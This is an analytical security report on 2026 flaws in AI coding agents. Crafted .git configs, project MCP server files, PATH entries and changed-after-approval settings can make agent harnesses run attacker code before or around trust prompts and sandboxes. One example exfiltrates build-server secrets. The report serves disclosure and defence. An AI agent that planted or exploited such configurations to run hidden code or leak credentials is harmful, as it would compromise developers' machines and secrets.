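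Francisco Rosales, a researcher at the security company Manifold, tried the setting on command-line coding agents in the summer of 2026. On September 1, Manifold published eight findings in seven agents under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that four of the eight still worked when Manifold retested them that day. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) states that Manifold tested seven agents and all seven failed. But Manifold also said it had found the pattern in agents it did not name, so the seven are a selection and can't be used to calculate a failure rate for coding agents in general.

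### Eight findings and their status

The approval prompt and the sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) apply to what the model proposes, so they don't cover the Git commands that the harness itself runs in the background. In *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, paddo (2026) notes that every demonstration Manifold published used a zip archive containing a `.git` folder rather than a cloned repository.

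The agents differed in how soon the project's command ran. In the table, "confirmed" means that Manifold saw the command run in that version.

| Agent | When the command ran | Affected versions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | 2.1.193 confirmed | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, `claude ultrareview` | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | 2.1.252 confirmed | Open on September 1; probably closed on October 30 |
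| Codex (OpenAI) | While the agent collected information about the repository | Command-line versions 0.102.0 to 0.130.0, and the desktop apps | Fixed in 0.131.0 and in the 26.519 desktop builds |
| Cursor | Not stated | Not stated | Fixed, without an advisory |
| goose | When the user ran `goose review`, before any contact with the model | All before 1.44.0 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | 0.18.2 to 0.21.0 | Open on September 1; fix added to the source code on September 2 |
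| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Before the user signed in | 0.19.6 and 0.22.3 confirmed | Open on September 1; no known fix |
| Grok Build (xAI) | On the first keystroke | 0.2.93 and 1.0.13 confirmed | Open on September 1; no known fix |

The developers of Hermes Agent did not respond to Manifold's six attempts to reach them. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, assigned the CVE number instead. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71963* (2026) shows that VulnCheck reserved the number on August 8 and published the record on September 3. By then the developers had a fix. HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* reports that they merged it the day after Manifold's disclosure but the newest numbered release, 0.21.0, did not yet include it. Users therefore need a build later than 0.21.0.

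Accounts differ on when the command runs in Hermes Agent. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* says it runs once the user sends a message, while The Hacker News and HOL say it runs earlier. Each may be right about at least one way of triggering the command, since the fix covers seven separate parts of the program that call Git automatically.

Qwen Code and Grok Build have released many versions since Manifold's retest. FreshPorts' *qwen-code* (2026) lists Qwen Code 0.26.9 in November, and Releasebot's *Grok Build Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates Grok Build 1.0.77 to November 5. Neither the change list in *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.23.2* nor Grok Build's notes from October 20 to November 5 mention a fix for Git settings. This is weak evidence that the flaws remain, because vendors often leave security fixes out of their release notes. Until someone retests the agents, users should inspect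 `.git/config` before starting either one in a folder they received as copied files.

The severity scores are a poor guide to which agent was most exposed. OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026) gives the goose flaw 7.0, while VulnCheck gives the one in Hermes Agent 8.6 on the same version of CVSS. Part of the gap arises because the goose assessors assumed an attacker with local access and an ordinary account on the machine, while the Hermes assessors assumed one on the network with no account. In both cases, the attacker has to get a prepared folder to a developer. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) lists 7.3 for Codex, under the older CVSS 3.1.

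### The flaw that returned to Claude Code

On November 5, 2025, Anthropic released version 2.0.34 of Claude Code, which stopped running `git status` before the trust prompt. Manifold found that version 2.1.193, released on June 25, 2026, ran the command before the prompt again, and reported this the next day. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.196. The security vendor grith says the fix came three days after the report.

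Nobody has published which release brought the flaw back. Manifold confirmed it only in version 2.1.193, so users may have been exposed for anywhere from a day to most of the seven months since the first fix. paddo read the release notes for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version until early September, and found no mention of Git or the trust prompt.

On July 15, Manifold reported a second path, through the command `claude ultrareview`, which sends a project for a paid review in the cloud. This path used a different Git setting, which Manifold has not named. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket, and the path still worked in version 2.1.252 on September 1. Digital Matters listed it as unresolved in a September 28 article. The trust check Anthropic added to `/ultrareview` on October 30 probably blocks this path. Developers can protect themselves by updating and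 not running the review in a folder received as copied files.

A regression test repeats an old attack on each new release. To catch the June flaw, a tester would have needed to put a marker in `core.fsmonitor` and leave the trust prompt unanswered. Checking only that `git status` no longer ran at startup would have been too narrow, because agents also call `git diff`, which triggers the same setting.

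The test also needs a control, since an empty log can mean that the marker is broken. paddo included one when testing Claude Code 2.1.259 in September. paddo first gave Claude Code a one-word prompt in a folder it had never trusted, and the log stayed empty. Running a plain `git status` in the same folder then triggered the marker, which confirmed that it worked. But paddo ran Claude Code in headless mode, which does not reproduce the interactive startup where Manifold had found the regression.

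Even a sound startup test would have missed the second path, because the user reaches it through a separate command. Anthropic added that command in version 2.1.111, after fixing Sonar's findings, and the new feature made its own Git calls. A regression suite therefore has to run every feature that calls Git. Testers can catch new callers by giving the agent a stand-in for Git, like the one Datadog used, and rejecting the build if any call lacks the expected protections.

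The fix for Hermes Agent comes with tests this broad. HOL reports that they use the real Git program to try ten ways Hermes could start a project's command automatically, and that the fix blocks all ten. Git has one option that turns off external comparison programs and another that turns off programs for converting files to text. The tests also check these options separately and show that using only one leaves the other route open.

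### What the duplicate reports suggest

By paddo's count, vendors closed five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates. These include both reports sent to Anthropic and one each sent to Cursor and xAI. The fifth is presumably the Codex report, since the goose developers acknowledged theirs, Alibaba accepted the one it received, and the Hermes developers never answered.

OpenAI's records show the same overlap. On September 1 the company published three CVEs for Codex and credited three unrelated research groups. CVE-2026-19592 covers `core.fsmonitor`, CVE-2026-19590 covers the setting that tells Git where to find hooks, and CVE-2026-19593 covers one that tells Git where to find its rules for handling files. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) credits CVE-2026-19593 to Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs, who reported it through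 the hacking contest Pwn2Own. OpenAI received that report on June 2, more than three weeks before Manifold reported anything to Anthropic.

So many people found the flaw in one summer that it was probably easy to find. It required no new technique. Justin Steven's 2022 article *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* had explained the abuse in detail, and Sonar described the Claude Code case in April 2026. An attacker could have read the same articles and tried the setting on another agent. A vendor that receives one such report has good reason to assume that other people know about the flaw.

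The duplicates do not show that attackers used it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590* found no reports of attackers exploiting the Codex hooks flaw as of December 1, and HOL found no public evidence of attacks on Hermes Agent when it wrote about the fix.

They also don't prove paddo's conclusion that five other researchers made the same discoveries independently. One of the five reports matched an internal ticket at Anthropic, which an employee might have opened without any outside report. Several finders may also have started from Sonar's article, in which case the overlap reflects how widely people had read about the flaw more than how easy it was to discover independently. Outsiders cannot see the earlier reports, so they have to trust the vendor's judgement that two reports describe the same problem.

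Heavy overlap in findings suggests that researchers have found nearly everything only if they worked independently and their full results are public. The Codex records suggest that more flaws remain, because they cover three different settings that led to the same outcome. Git has other settings that can start a program, and the duplicate count doesn't show how many of those still work in some agent.

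Users can also learn little from a duplicate label about whether they are safe. xAI matched Manifold's report to one from July 1 that it had already closed as informative, meaning it saw no security problem to fix. The flaw still worked two months later. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* argues that a vendor that closes a report as a duplicate has read it and recognised the problem, which makes a long delay harder to excuse. This criticism is fair for the two cases that stayed open, but Anthropic also closed the startup report as a duplicate and fixed that flaw within days.

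### Overriding Git settings on every call

Microsoft fixed VS Code by making Git wait for the user's trust. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that Manifold recommends another defence, in which companies that build agents neutralise dangerous Git settings on every call the agent makes in the background. They can do this with Git's `-c` option, which sets a value for a single call and overrides the project's own settings. If the agent switches `core.fsmonitor` off this way, Git will not start the program that the project's file names for that setting. Developers cannot get the same protection from their general Git settings because the project's settings override them, as Digital Matters points out.

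grith, which sells a tool for supervising coding agents, tested this defence on September 9 against the protection that Git introduced in 2022, `safe.bareRepository`. It prepared an ordinary repository with a marker in `core.fsmonitor` and ran `git status` in it three times, using Git 2.43.0:

- with Git's normal settings, the marker appeared
- with `safe.bareRepository` set to `explicit`, the marker appeared again
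- with `core.fsmonitor` blank for that call, nothing happened

When grith tried a bare repository hidden inside a project, Git refused it, so the second result does not mean that Git's protection is faulty. GitSpawn used a normal repository, which the protection doesn't cover, so a developer who followed the common advice to turn on `safe.bareRepository` would still have been vulnerable.

grith has a commercial interest in showing that existing defences fall short, but this test needs only Git and a text file, so anyone can repeat it. It shows which option works. To learn which agents use that option, grith searched the program files of several versions for the relevant text. Claude Code 2.1.263 and two later versions contained overrides for `core.fsmonitor`, for the hooks folder and for bare repositories. Codex 0.153.4 contained neither of the two settings grith looked for, although OpenAI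 had fixed the flaw in 0.131.0.

The Codex result shows a limit of the method, since a vendor can fix the flaw without leaving such text behind. The text in Claude Code shows only that the program can apply the overrides, which does not establish grith's claim that Anthropic blanks the setting on every call. A tester would have to watch the actual calls to check that. There is reason for caution because Manifold reported that the `claude ultrareview` feature failed to remove a setting that mattered.

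Overrides also have to cover more than one setting. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49959* (2026) describes a related flaw in Hermes WebUI, where the ways to run a command included Git's login and network settings and environment variables that Git inherited. An agent therefore also has to clean the environment it passes to Git.

A list of settings that name programs would miss those that are dangerous only because of what the agent does with them, such as the user's email address in Git's settings. In September 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025) recorded that Claude Code read this address at startup and inserted it into a shell command without making it safe first. A project could replace the address with shell code, which would run before the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.105.

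An agent is safer with both defences. Delaying Git until the user grants trust protects only users who decline, while overrides also protect those who accept and work in headless runs. Steven began his 2022 research believing that the vulnerable part is the tool that calls Git in an untrusted repository, and he had the strong impression that Git's security team agreed. If that view is right, each agent's vendor has to build both defences itself.

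### A Cursor flaw that came with a clone

Manifold's GitSpawn findings all required a copied folder, but a separate finding in Cursor's command-line agent did not. Cursor can start the agent in a new worktree to keep its changes away from the developer's own files. A new worktree has no build output, so the agent runs a setup step first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that this step took commands from a configuration file in the repository and passed them to a shell before the user had answered the trust prompt. The file was part of the project's tracked source, so an ordinary clone included it.

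Cursor had fixed a similar flaw in 2025, in which another file in the same folder of a project could start an attacker's server as soon as the user opened the project (CVE-2025-64109). It introduced the worktree feature five months later. A regression test for the old file would have missed the new flaw, because the worktree feature read a different file. To catch the flaw, a tester would have had to list every project file the feature reads and try a marker in each.

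Manifold reported the worktree flaw on July 20, 2026. Three days later, Cursor released build 2026.07.23-e383d2b, which moved the setup step after the trust prompt. On July 29, Cursor closed the report as informative, saying that an attack requires the user to clone or open a hostile repository and that the report had not demonstrated a way around the trust prompt. Manifold replied that people use the product to work on cloned repositories, and that the 2025 flaw, which Cursor had treated as a vulnerability, had the same requirement. Cursor's second reason is hard to reconcile with its fix, because the setup step had run before the trust prompt until then.

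Cursor published no advisory, and its July changelog does not mention the build. A developer still using an older version would have had to learn of the problem from Manifold's account, published on August 10. Manifold said that even after the fix, current builds still run the setup step outside the sandbox for users who have switched the sandbox on. Developers can protect themselves when opening an unfamiliar project by using Cursor's documented option to skip worktree setup.

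## What four agents start once a folder is trusted: tests by Adversa and Datadog

Vendors fixed many of the flaws described so far by blocking a project's commands until the developer accepts the trust prompt. This protects developers who decline, but those who want the agent's help with the project have to accept, and the project's settings then take effect. In May 2026, Adversa AI published a test of what starts at that moment in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent (Cursor CLI) and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Datadog Security Labs published a similar test of Codex and Claude Code in August. In each agent, a program from the project ran before the user had typed a prompt.

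### One test project for four agents

Rony Utevsky, a researcher at Adversa AI, started with Claude Code 2.1.129. His test project contained two settings files, one defining an MCP server whose start command opened the calculator and the other approving that server in advance. Check Point had used the same combination in 2025, when the calculator opened before the user could answer the trust prompt. Anthropic then made the server wait for the user's answer. In Utevsky's test, the calculator opened only after the user pressed Enter to accept, but Claude Code showed no further prompt and the session then looked normal.

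Anthropic declined the report. Adversa AI then tested the other three agents. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company wanted to know whether the problem was specific to Claude Code. Adversa AI added equivalent settings files so that a tester could open the same project in each agent. All four agents started the project's server as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. Adversa AI named the finding TrustFall.

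The server runs outside any sandbox, so it can read SSH keys, cloud credentials and the source code of other projects. An attacker doesn't need to add a script to the project, because the server's definition can hold the whole program as text in the `command` and `args` fields of `.mcp.json`. A reviewer needs to read those fields, because a search for unfamiliar script files would miss the program.

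Adversa AI chose not to report TrustFall to each vendor separately because it considered the problem a convention, not a vulnerability that can be disclosed to a vendor. This is debatable, since each vendor writes its own prompt and could have changed it. As a result, the report includes a response only from Anthropic. Adversa AI gives a version number only for Claude Code, so later testers cannot tell which releases of the other three agents it examined.

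### What each prompt disclosed

The four agents differed in what they showed the user before starting the server. This table shows the prompts as of May 2026.

| Agent | Did the prompt mention MCP servers? | Did it list them? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

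The default answer matters because a user who presses Enter without reading accepts the project's settings.

Of the four agents, Gemini CLI disclosed the most. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* notes that its list of server names gives a careful reader something to inspect. But the attacker chooses those names, and Adversa AI points out that a hostile server could be called "linter" or "prettier". The user still has to open the settings file and read the command to find out what a server runs.

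The Claude Code row seems to conflict with Anthropic's current documentation, which describes a separate approval prompt for servers in `.mcp.json`. That prompt doesn't appear in the test because the project's second file already approves the server, and this approval counts once the user trusts the folder. A project that defines a server without approving it should still trigger the separate prompt. A tester can check this by running the project with and without the approval.

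The documentation therefore still matches what Utevsky found in Claude Code. Google, Cursor and GitHub may have changed their prompts since May, so a tester should open the shared project in a current release before relying on the other three rows.

### Other settings that Claude Code restricted

Claude Code did not treat all risky settings this way. Adversa AI compared several and found that a project could not set some of them at all, including the one that chooses where Claude Code keeps its memory files and the one that suppresses a warning about skipping permission prompts.

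If a project asked for `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips those prompts, Claude Code displayed a second warning in red after the trust prompt, with "No, exit" as the default answer. The two settings that approve MCP servers had neither protection.

Adversa AI argues that `bypassPermissions` mode is less dangerous than starting MCP servers, yet Anthropic warns about it more strongly. In `bypassPermissions` mode, an attacker still has to manipulate the model into running a harmful command, whereas an MCP server runs as soon as the harness starts it. Adversa is right about this difference, but the possible damage is similar, because a shell command from the model also runs with the user's privileges.

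Adversa AI's comparison gets two details wrong. It says `autoMode`, another blocked setting, auto-approves Claude Code's built-in tools. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, `autoMode` adds rules for a classifier, a separate model that reviews actions in place of the user. Blocking it in project files is still sensible, because a project could otherwise loosen the review. Adversa AI also lists `bypassPermissions` as blocked from project files since version 2.1.53, which contradicts its finding that version 2.1.129 accepted the setting after a warning. Anthropic dates the block to version 2.1.257.

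That later block widened the gap Adversa AI had described. Some of Anthropic's other restrictions prevent much smaller risks, such as a project relabelling the models in Claude Code's menu or remapping the user's keystrokes. Yet once the user trusts the folder, the project can approve a program that Claude Code starts on the user's machine.

Adversa AI counts the project's permission list as a third way to run code silently, though a less direct one, because the model has to choose a matching action. In Adversa AI's example, the list approves a tool from the attacker's own MCP server. That server must be running before the model can use the tool, so its code could already have done harm. A list that approves shell commands would give the attacker something new.

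### Runs with no prompt to answer

For the headless test, Adversa AI used Anthropic's official GitHub Action, a ready-made component that runs Claude Code on a build server. The action starts Claude Code through a software library, so there is no terminal to show the trust prompt. It also approves the project's MCP servers automatically. An attacker therefore needs only a `.mcp.json` file that defines a server.

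Adversa AI also tested a build server, which has no screen on which to see a calculator open. It planted a fake secret among the build server's environment variables and wrote an MCP server that sent all of them to a web address. The secret arrived seconds after the run began, which showed that the MCP server had started and could read whatever credentials the run had.

Adversa AI recommends its test projects as free of network activity, but elsewhere says the headless version sends environment variables to an address the tester chooses. The headless version should run only where every secret is fake. A tester can get the same evidence more safely by having the server write the planted value to a local file.

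According to Anthropic, most cloud sessions also load a project's servers without asking, because Claude Code cannot show the approval prompt there. An agent could instead refuse to continue, as Gemini CLI does in an untrusted folder when its folder-trust feature is on.

If trusting a folder is consent, then in a headless run the consent has to come from whoever set up the build, since that person chose the repository and the events that start a run. But a pull request can bring in settings that somebody else wrote later, and nobody has agreed to those. Adversa AI concludes that headless runs have no consent step, and its case is strongest here. It ran its test in its own repository, so the test does not show how much a stranger's pull request could reach. That depends on which pull requests start a run and what credentials the run receives.

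Adversa AI advises teams to run Claude Code headlessly only on branches whose changes someone has reviewed, and to keep production credentials off the machines that run it. It also suggests an automatic check that fails any pull request that adds or changes `.mcp.json`. Without this check, a reviewer could miss the server definition among other changes.

Claude Code also has options for ignoring a project's configuration. According to Anthropic, `--strict-mcp-config` makes it load the servers specified by the person starting the run and skip those in the project's file. `--setting-sources` can leave out the project's settings.

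### A Codex server that needed no second approval

OpenAI's Codex asks the user to review a project's command hooks separately, even after the user has trusted the folder. Given this protection, Datadog Security Labs wanted to know whether a project could run code at startup without a hook.

The Codex test used an MCP server, a Python program stored in the project. Codex reads a project's server definitions from `.codex/config.toml`, which can set each server's program, arguments, working folder and environment. The file can also name variables from Codex's own environment to pass to the server. With the folder trusted, Codex started the test server as soon as the project opened, without anyone sending a prompt or using one of the server's tools.

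A hook and a local MCP server can both make the harness start a program at the beginning of a session, but Codex asked for a second decision only about the hook. A developer who had seen that prompt might reasonably expect Codex to ask about other startup commands too. The hook review is still useful, but a tester has to check separately whether each other setting that can start a program has similar protection.

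In *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, an article on an independent blog, Vaughan (2026) reports that declining the trust prompt stops the server. The prompt shown in the article defaults to "no". If Codex works this way, a developer who presses Enter without reading refuses trust, whereas the same keypress grants it in all four agents that Adversa AI tested. A tester can check this in a current release by pressing Enter at the prompt and seeing whether the marker appears.

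### A project that supplied its own Git

For Claude Code, Datadog Security Labs looked for a setting that reviewers would be less likely to notice than a hook. It chose `PATH`, the system's search path for programs. The test worked like this:

1. The project's settings file placed a folder from the project at the front of `PATH`.
2. Once the folder was trusted, Claude Code applied the new value.
3. Claude Code called `git` to collect information about the repository, without giving the program's full location.
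4. The system searched the folders in order and found the project's own file named `git`.
5. That file wrote a line to a log and then passed the call to the real Git.

The defences against hostile Git settings do not help here. Waiting to run Git until the user accepts the prompt makes no difference, because the project's variable takes effect only after that. Overriding dangerous settings on each call fails too, because the program that receives the overrides is not Git. An agent would have to find the real Git before applying the project's variables, and then call it by its full path.

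Anthropic has since changed how Claude Code finds programs on Windows. According to its release notes for November 9, 2026, Claude Code now skips relative entries in `PATH` when it looks for programs it starts itself, such as Git. A relative entry gives a folder's location relative to the folder the program is running in. Attackers seldom know where a developer will save the project, so a relative entry is useful to them, and Datadog's test used one.

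The release notes from late October to November 10 list no matching change for macOS or Linux. Developers on those systems should read the `env` block of `.claude/settings.json` before trusting an unfamiliar project.

### Why a list of forbidden variables stays incomplete

Datadog Security Labs points out that banning dangerous variables by name leaves gaps, because a variable's effect depends on the program that reads it. `BASH_ENV` does nothing until a compatible Bash process starts, and `NODE_OPTIONS` has no effect until Node.js runs. A developer may have hundreds of programs installed, and any of them could load a file named by some variable. The agent's vendor cannot know all these variables, and the next program installed may add more.

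Projects have ordinary reasons to change `PATH`, such as making their own build tools available, so banning such changes would break legitimate work. The danger depends on the new value and which program uses it.

Claude Code already has some lists of this kind. According to Anthropic, a project's settings cannot turn on most of the variables that control where Claude Code exports its usage data. This list is easier to maintain because the variables control Anthropic's own program. Another list protects credentials when a project defines a remote MCP server. Anthropic says that Claude Code treats a variable such as `NPM_TOKEN` as empty if the server's address or headers refer to it. But `API_KEY` is not on the list, so Claude Code sends its value, and a developer who keeps a secret under that name is unprotected even though the list works as intended.

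A vendor could avoid the problem by accepting only variables it has approved, or by applying a project's variables only to commands that the user or the model starts. The second option would have blocked the attack in Datadog's test, where the harness itself called Git, but it would not protect a later command that the model runs with the same variables.

### Whether accepting the prompt is informed consent

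According to Adversa AI, Anthropic holds that a user who accepts the trust prompt consents to the project's whole configuration, including both files in the test project. On this view, code crosses a security boundary only if it runs before the user answers. The advisory for Check Point's MCP finding uses the same boundary, and GCVE describes that fault as code running before the user had accepted. Adversa AI accepts the boundary but objects that the prompt does not tell users what they are authorising.

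A good argument for Anthropic's position is that a developer who asks an agent to work on a project will probably let it run the project's tests or build scripts, which the project's supplier also controls. Somebody who does not trust the project enough to start its MCP server should hesitate to run its tests. A single boundary is also easy to explain and test.

The current prompt also gives some warning. It asks whether the user created or trusts the project, and says that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Adversa AI says the prompt no longer mentions code execution, but the text it quotes includes "execute files".

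But the user is allowing more than those words describe. "Here" suggests that the effects stay inside the folder, while an MCP server can read any file the user can. Because the sentence is about what Claude Code will be able to do, the user could also easily expect to see a request first, but in TrustFall the server started immediately.

Before version 2.1, the prompt included a warning that `.mcp.json` could run code, and it let the user trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. Anthropic removed the warning and that option. A developer who wants help reading unfamiliar code must now know about the command-line options to keep the servers off.

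Claude Code's other safeguards also suggest that one answer should not be treated as consent to everything. Claude Code has a separate prompt about MCP servers, which would be unnecessary if trusting a folder covered its whole configuration. In March 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that let users miss this prompt the first time they trusted a folder, and *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) lists this as a security fix. In Adversa AI's test, users missed the same prompt because the project had approved its own server. Users learned equally little about the server in both cases. The approval in Adversa AI's project was at least visible in a file, but the person asking for trust had written it.

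According to Adversa AI, Anthropic replied that the permission mode and the MCP settings affect different parts of Claude Code. Anthropic said the red warning is an extra layer of protection for one part and does not mean that the other lacks a boundary. Anthropic thus explains why the warning exists, but not why starting an unknown program needs less explanation than changing the permission mode.

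Adversa AI's claim that users are clearly not making an informed decision is less well supported, because the company did not study any users. It also says developers click through generic trust prompts dozens of times a week. If so, clearer wording might change few decisions. An experiment could test this by showing some developers the current prompt and others a prompt containing the server's command, then comparing how many decline.

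The current prompt's wording settles part of the dispute even without that experiment. A user who accepts the prompt has agreed to trust the project, and Anthropic can reasonably decide what the agent does with that trust. But this is not informed consent to a particular server, because Claude Code has not shown the user that the server exists.

### Proposed changes to prompts and settings

Adversa AI proposes three changes to Claude Code:

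- ignore MCP approvals and permission lists from any settings file inside the project
- show a separate warning before starting MCP servers, with "no" as the default answer
- ask about each new server by name, even if the user's settings already approve it

The first change would prevent a project from approving its own server, even if the user never reads a prompt. But each developer on a team would have to approve shared servers in their own general settings. Developers who did this by approving all project servers could end up less safe, because Anthropic says approvals from a user's general settings apply even in folders the user has not trusted. The third change would reduce that risk, but a name alone reveals little, so the prompt should also show the command.

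None of these changes would have stopped Datadog's test of Claude Code, which used an environment variable and no MCP server. Adversa AI also says more broadly that Claude Code should restrict every project setting that could give an attacker more ways to run code. That would cover `PATH`, but Adversa AI's list of settings to restrict next does not include environment variables. Codex had a similar gap when it asked for a second review of hooks but started MCP servers without one.

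Zed's restricted mode gives users more time to decide whether to trust a project, because they can read its code without first agreeing to run it. According to Zed's *Worktree trust*, a user can review the project's settings, MCP servers and language servers before trusting it. An icon in the title bar shows that the restrictions are still on. Users still have to recognise dangerous commands themselves.

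Organisations can act without waiting for a new design, but one of Adversa AI's recommendations needs correcting. The company advises administrators to set the MCP approvals and permission list in Claude Code's managed settings, and says that a project cannot then override them. This should work for `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, which is either on or off. But the approved servers and the permissions are lists, and Anthropic says that Claude Code normally combines lists from different settings levels. An empty list of approved servers in the managed settings would therefore probably leave the project's entries in force.

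Anthropic gives administrators stronger controls over MCP servers and permission rules. They can limit Claude Code to a fixed set of MCP servers or turn MCP off entirely. They can also set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore the allow rules in project files.

Individual developers can limit the damage by opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, as Datadog Security Labs recommends. The agent usually still needs to log in to the model's service, so the environment should have a separate key with a low spending limit and no access to a team's shared files.

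## Mindgard's test of settings that change after approval

Adversa AI and Datadog tested what starts when a user accepts the trust prompt. Agents usually remember this approval, but it can become outdated as the project changes.

Suppose a developer opens a team project in a coding agent on Monday. The project's settings define one MCP server, which searches the team's documentation. The developer reads the definition, finds nothing wrong and approves it. That evening, an attacker who has stolen a colleague's password changes one line of the settings so that the server's entry names a different program. On Tuesday, the developer downloads the latest changes and starts the agent, and the harness runs the new program without prompting the developer for approval.

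Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something once and later uses it without checking whether it has changed. Here the check is Monday's approval, and the gap between check and use can last as long as the agent stores that approval. A clearer prompt on Monday would not have helped, because the settings were harmless when the developer read them.

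This attack is harder than sending somebody a folder, because the attacker has to change a project the victim already uses. But the victim does not have to open anything unfamiliar.

### Three agents that kept the old approval

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes this flaw in Claude Code, Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex) and Gemini CLI. In each case, the user approved a project with harmless settings, and somebody then changed an MCP server's command. When the user reopened the project, the agent ran the new command without asking for approval. Mindgard reported all three cases within two weeks in February 2026.

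| Agent | File that changed | What the agent had recorded as approved | How the vendor closed the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `.mcp.json` | The folder and the server's name | Informative |
| Codex CLI | `.codex/config.toml` | The folder | Informational, priority P5 |
| Gemini CLI | `.gemini/settings.json` | The folder | Won't fix, intended behaviour |

Claude Code asks about a project's MCP servers separately from the trust prompt, but this check did not detect the change. In *MCP Config Swap*, Elliot Belt (the alias of the penetration tester Felix Billières) reports that he read the approval code in Claude Code 2.1.63 and found that it stored only the server's name. At each later start, Claude Code compared names and ignored the command, its arguments and its environment variables.

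Belt confirmed this by approving a server called "helper" and then pointing that name at a different script. The new script ran with the user's full privileges at the next start. A user who had chosen to approve all of the project's servers was more exposed, because an attacker could also add servers with new names. Anthropic also closed Belt's report as informative.

Mindgard found nine more ways to exploit the gap in Claude Code, all through files that Git tracks. Some ran commands, while others leaked data or injected instructions into the model's context. Its article does not list them, so later testers cannot use it to check which still work.

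In Codex, the file that defines MCP servers could also affect the sandbox, the rules for approving commands and the choice of model provider. A change to this file after approval could therefore weaken the restrictions on the model, even if the change didn't start a program. Gemini CLI's trust prompt named the project's servers, but only the first time the user opened the folder.

### The same flaw in Cursor

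Check Point had reported a flaw of this kind in the code editor Cursor seven months earlier. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) calls it MCPoison. Cursor asked the user to approve each new MCP server but recorded only the server's name. The researchers approved a harmless command and replaced it with a reverse shell, which ran every time the victim opened the project.

Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on July 29. Charikov and colleagues retested Cursor and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, triggered the approval prompt. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Cursor later published an advisory. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) lists the flaw's CVSS score as 7.2 (high).

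Mindgard calls its three reports nearly identical and compares them all with MCPoison. The Claude Code case is the most similar to MCPoison because Claude Code also prompted the user to approve a particular server, then accepted a different program under the same name. Codex and Gemini CLI prompted the user to approve only the folder, so OpenAI and Google can argue more consistently than Anthropic that the approval covered later changes to the folder's contents.

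According to Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code*, VS Code also asks the user to confirm trust before starting a server newly added to a project, and again before starting it with a changed configuration. If the user declines, the chat continues without that server's tools. Mindgard cites this rule but doesn't mention that VS Code does not ask if the user starts the server directly from the `mcp.json` file. VS Code also has an experimental setting that restarts servers automatically after a configuration change. A tester should check that VS Code still asks with this setting on.

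Mindgard's other comparison, with GitHub Actions, is weaker. GitHub may require a maintainer's approval before it runs automated jobs for a pull request from a fork, an outsider's copy of the project. That requirement does not cover a change made through a colleague's stolen account, because the colleague already has write access.

### Whether trust covers future contents

Anthropic told Mindgard that trusting a project means trusting its contents as they change, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review to catch harmful changes. Anthropic added in its reply to Belt that an attacker who can change a project's `.mcp.json` already has considerable trust within that project.

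The earlier argument about tests and build scripts also supports this position. Someone who can change the settings can often change the tests and scripts too, so asking the user to approve the settings again would still leave other ways to run code.

But developers choose when to run the tests, whereas the agent starts an MCP server as soon as they open the project. This difference matters most to someone who opens a project only to read it. For example, a reviewer may switch to a colleague's branch (a separate line of changes) to examine a pull request. The folder is the same, so the old approval still applies, and the agent can start a server from the branch's new settings before anyone has reviewed them.

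Mindgard makes several other objections. The trust prompt does not tell users that they are approving every future change. The people who can change a project come and go, so an approval given in January also covers changes by a contractor who joins in July. A reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a forty-file pull request, especially if the reviewer does not know that the word names a program the agent will start.

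The objection about wording supports a clearer prompt more than a second one, since Anthropic could tell users that their answer covers future changes. The objection about new contributors is harder to answer with a clearer prompt, because users cannot judge people who have not joined the project yet, and none of the three agents let users limit their trust to particular contributors or versions. Mindgard offers no measurements of how often reviewers miss such changes, but Anthropic would need the same evidence to justify relying on code review.

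### How often these settings change

OpenAI objected that if an agent asks for approval after every change, users may tire of the prompts and accept them without reading. It added that developers who use several tools could get overlapping prompts. Mindgard replied, without giving figures, that MCP settings and hooks often stay the same for months, so most users would see no new prompts in an ordinary week.

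The available studies mostly support Mindgard, although none of them counted changes to the three files in its tests. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories. About 58% had only one commit, the one that created the file. The median was 0.4 commits a month, compared with 0.6 for GitHub Actions workflows, the files that define a project's automated jobs. These figures include the first commit, so the rate of later changes is lower.

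However, half of the agent files were about four months old or newer, so they had had little time to change. Madatha also counted instruction files together with everything in the `.claude` folder, so the count mixes text for the model with settings that start programs.

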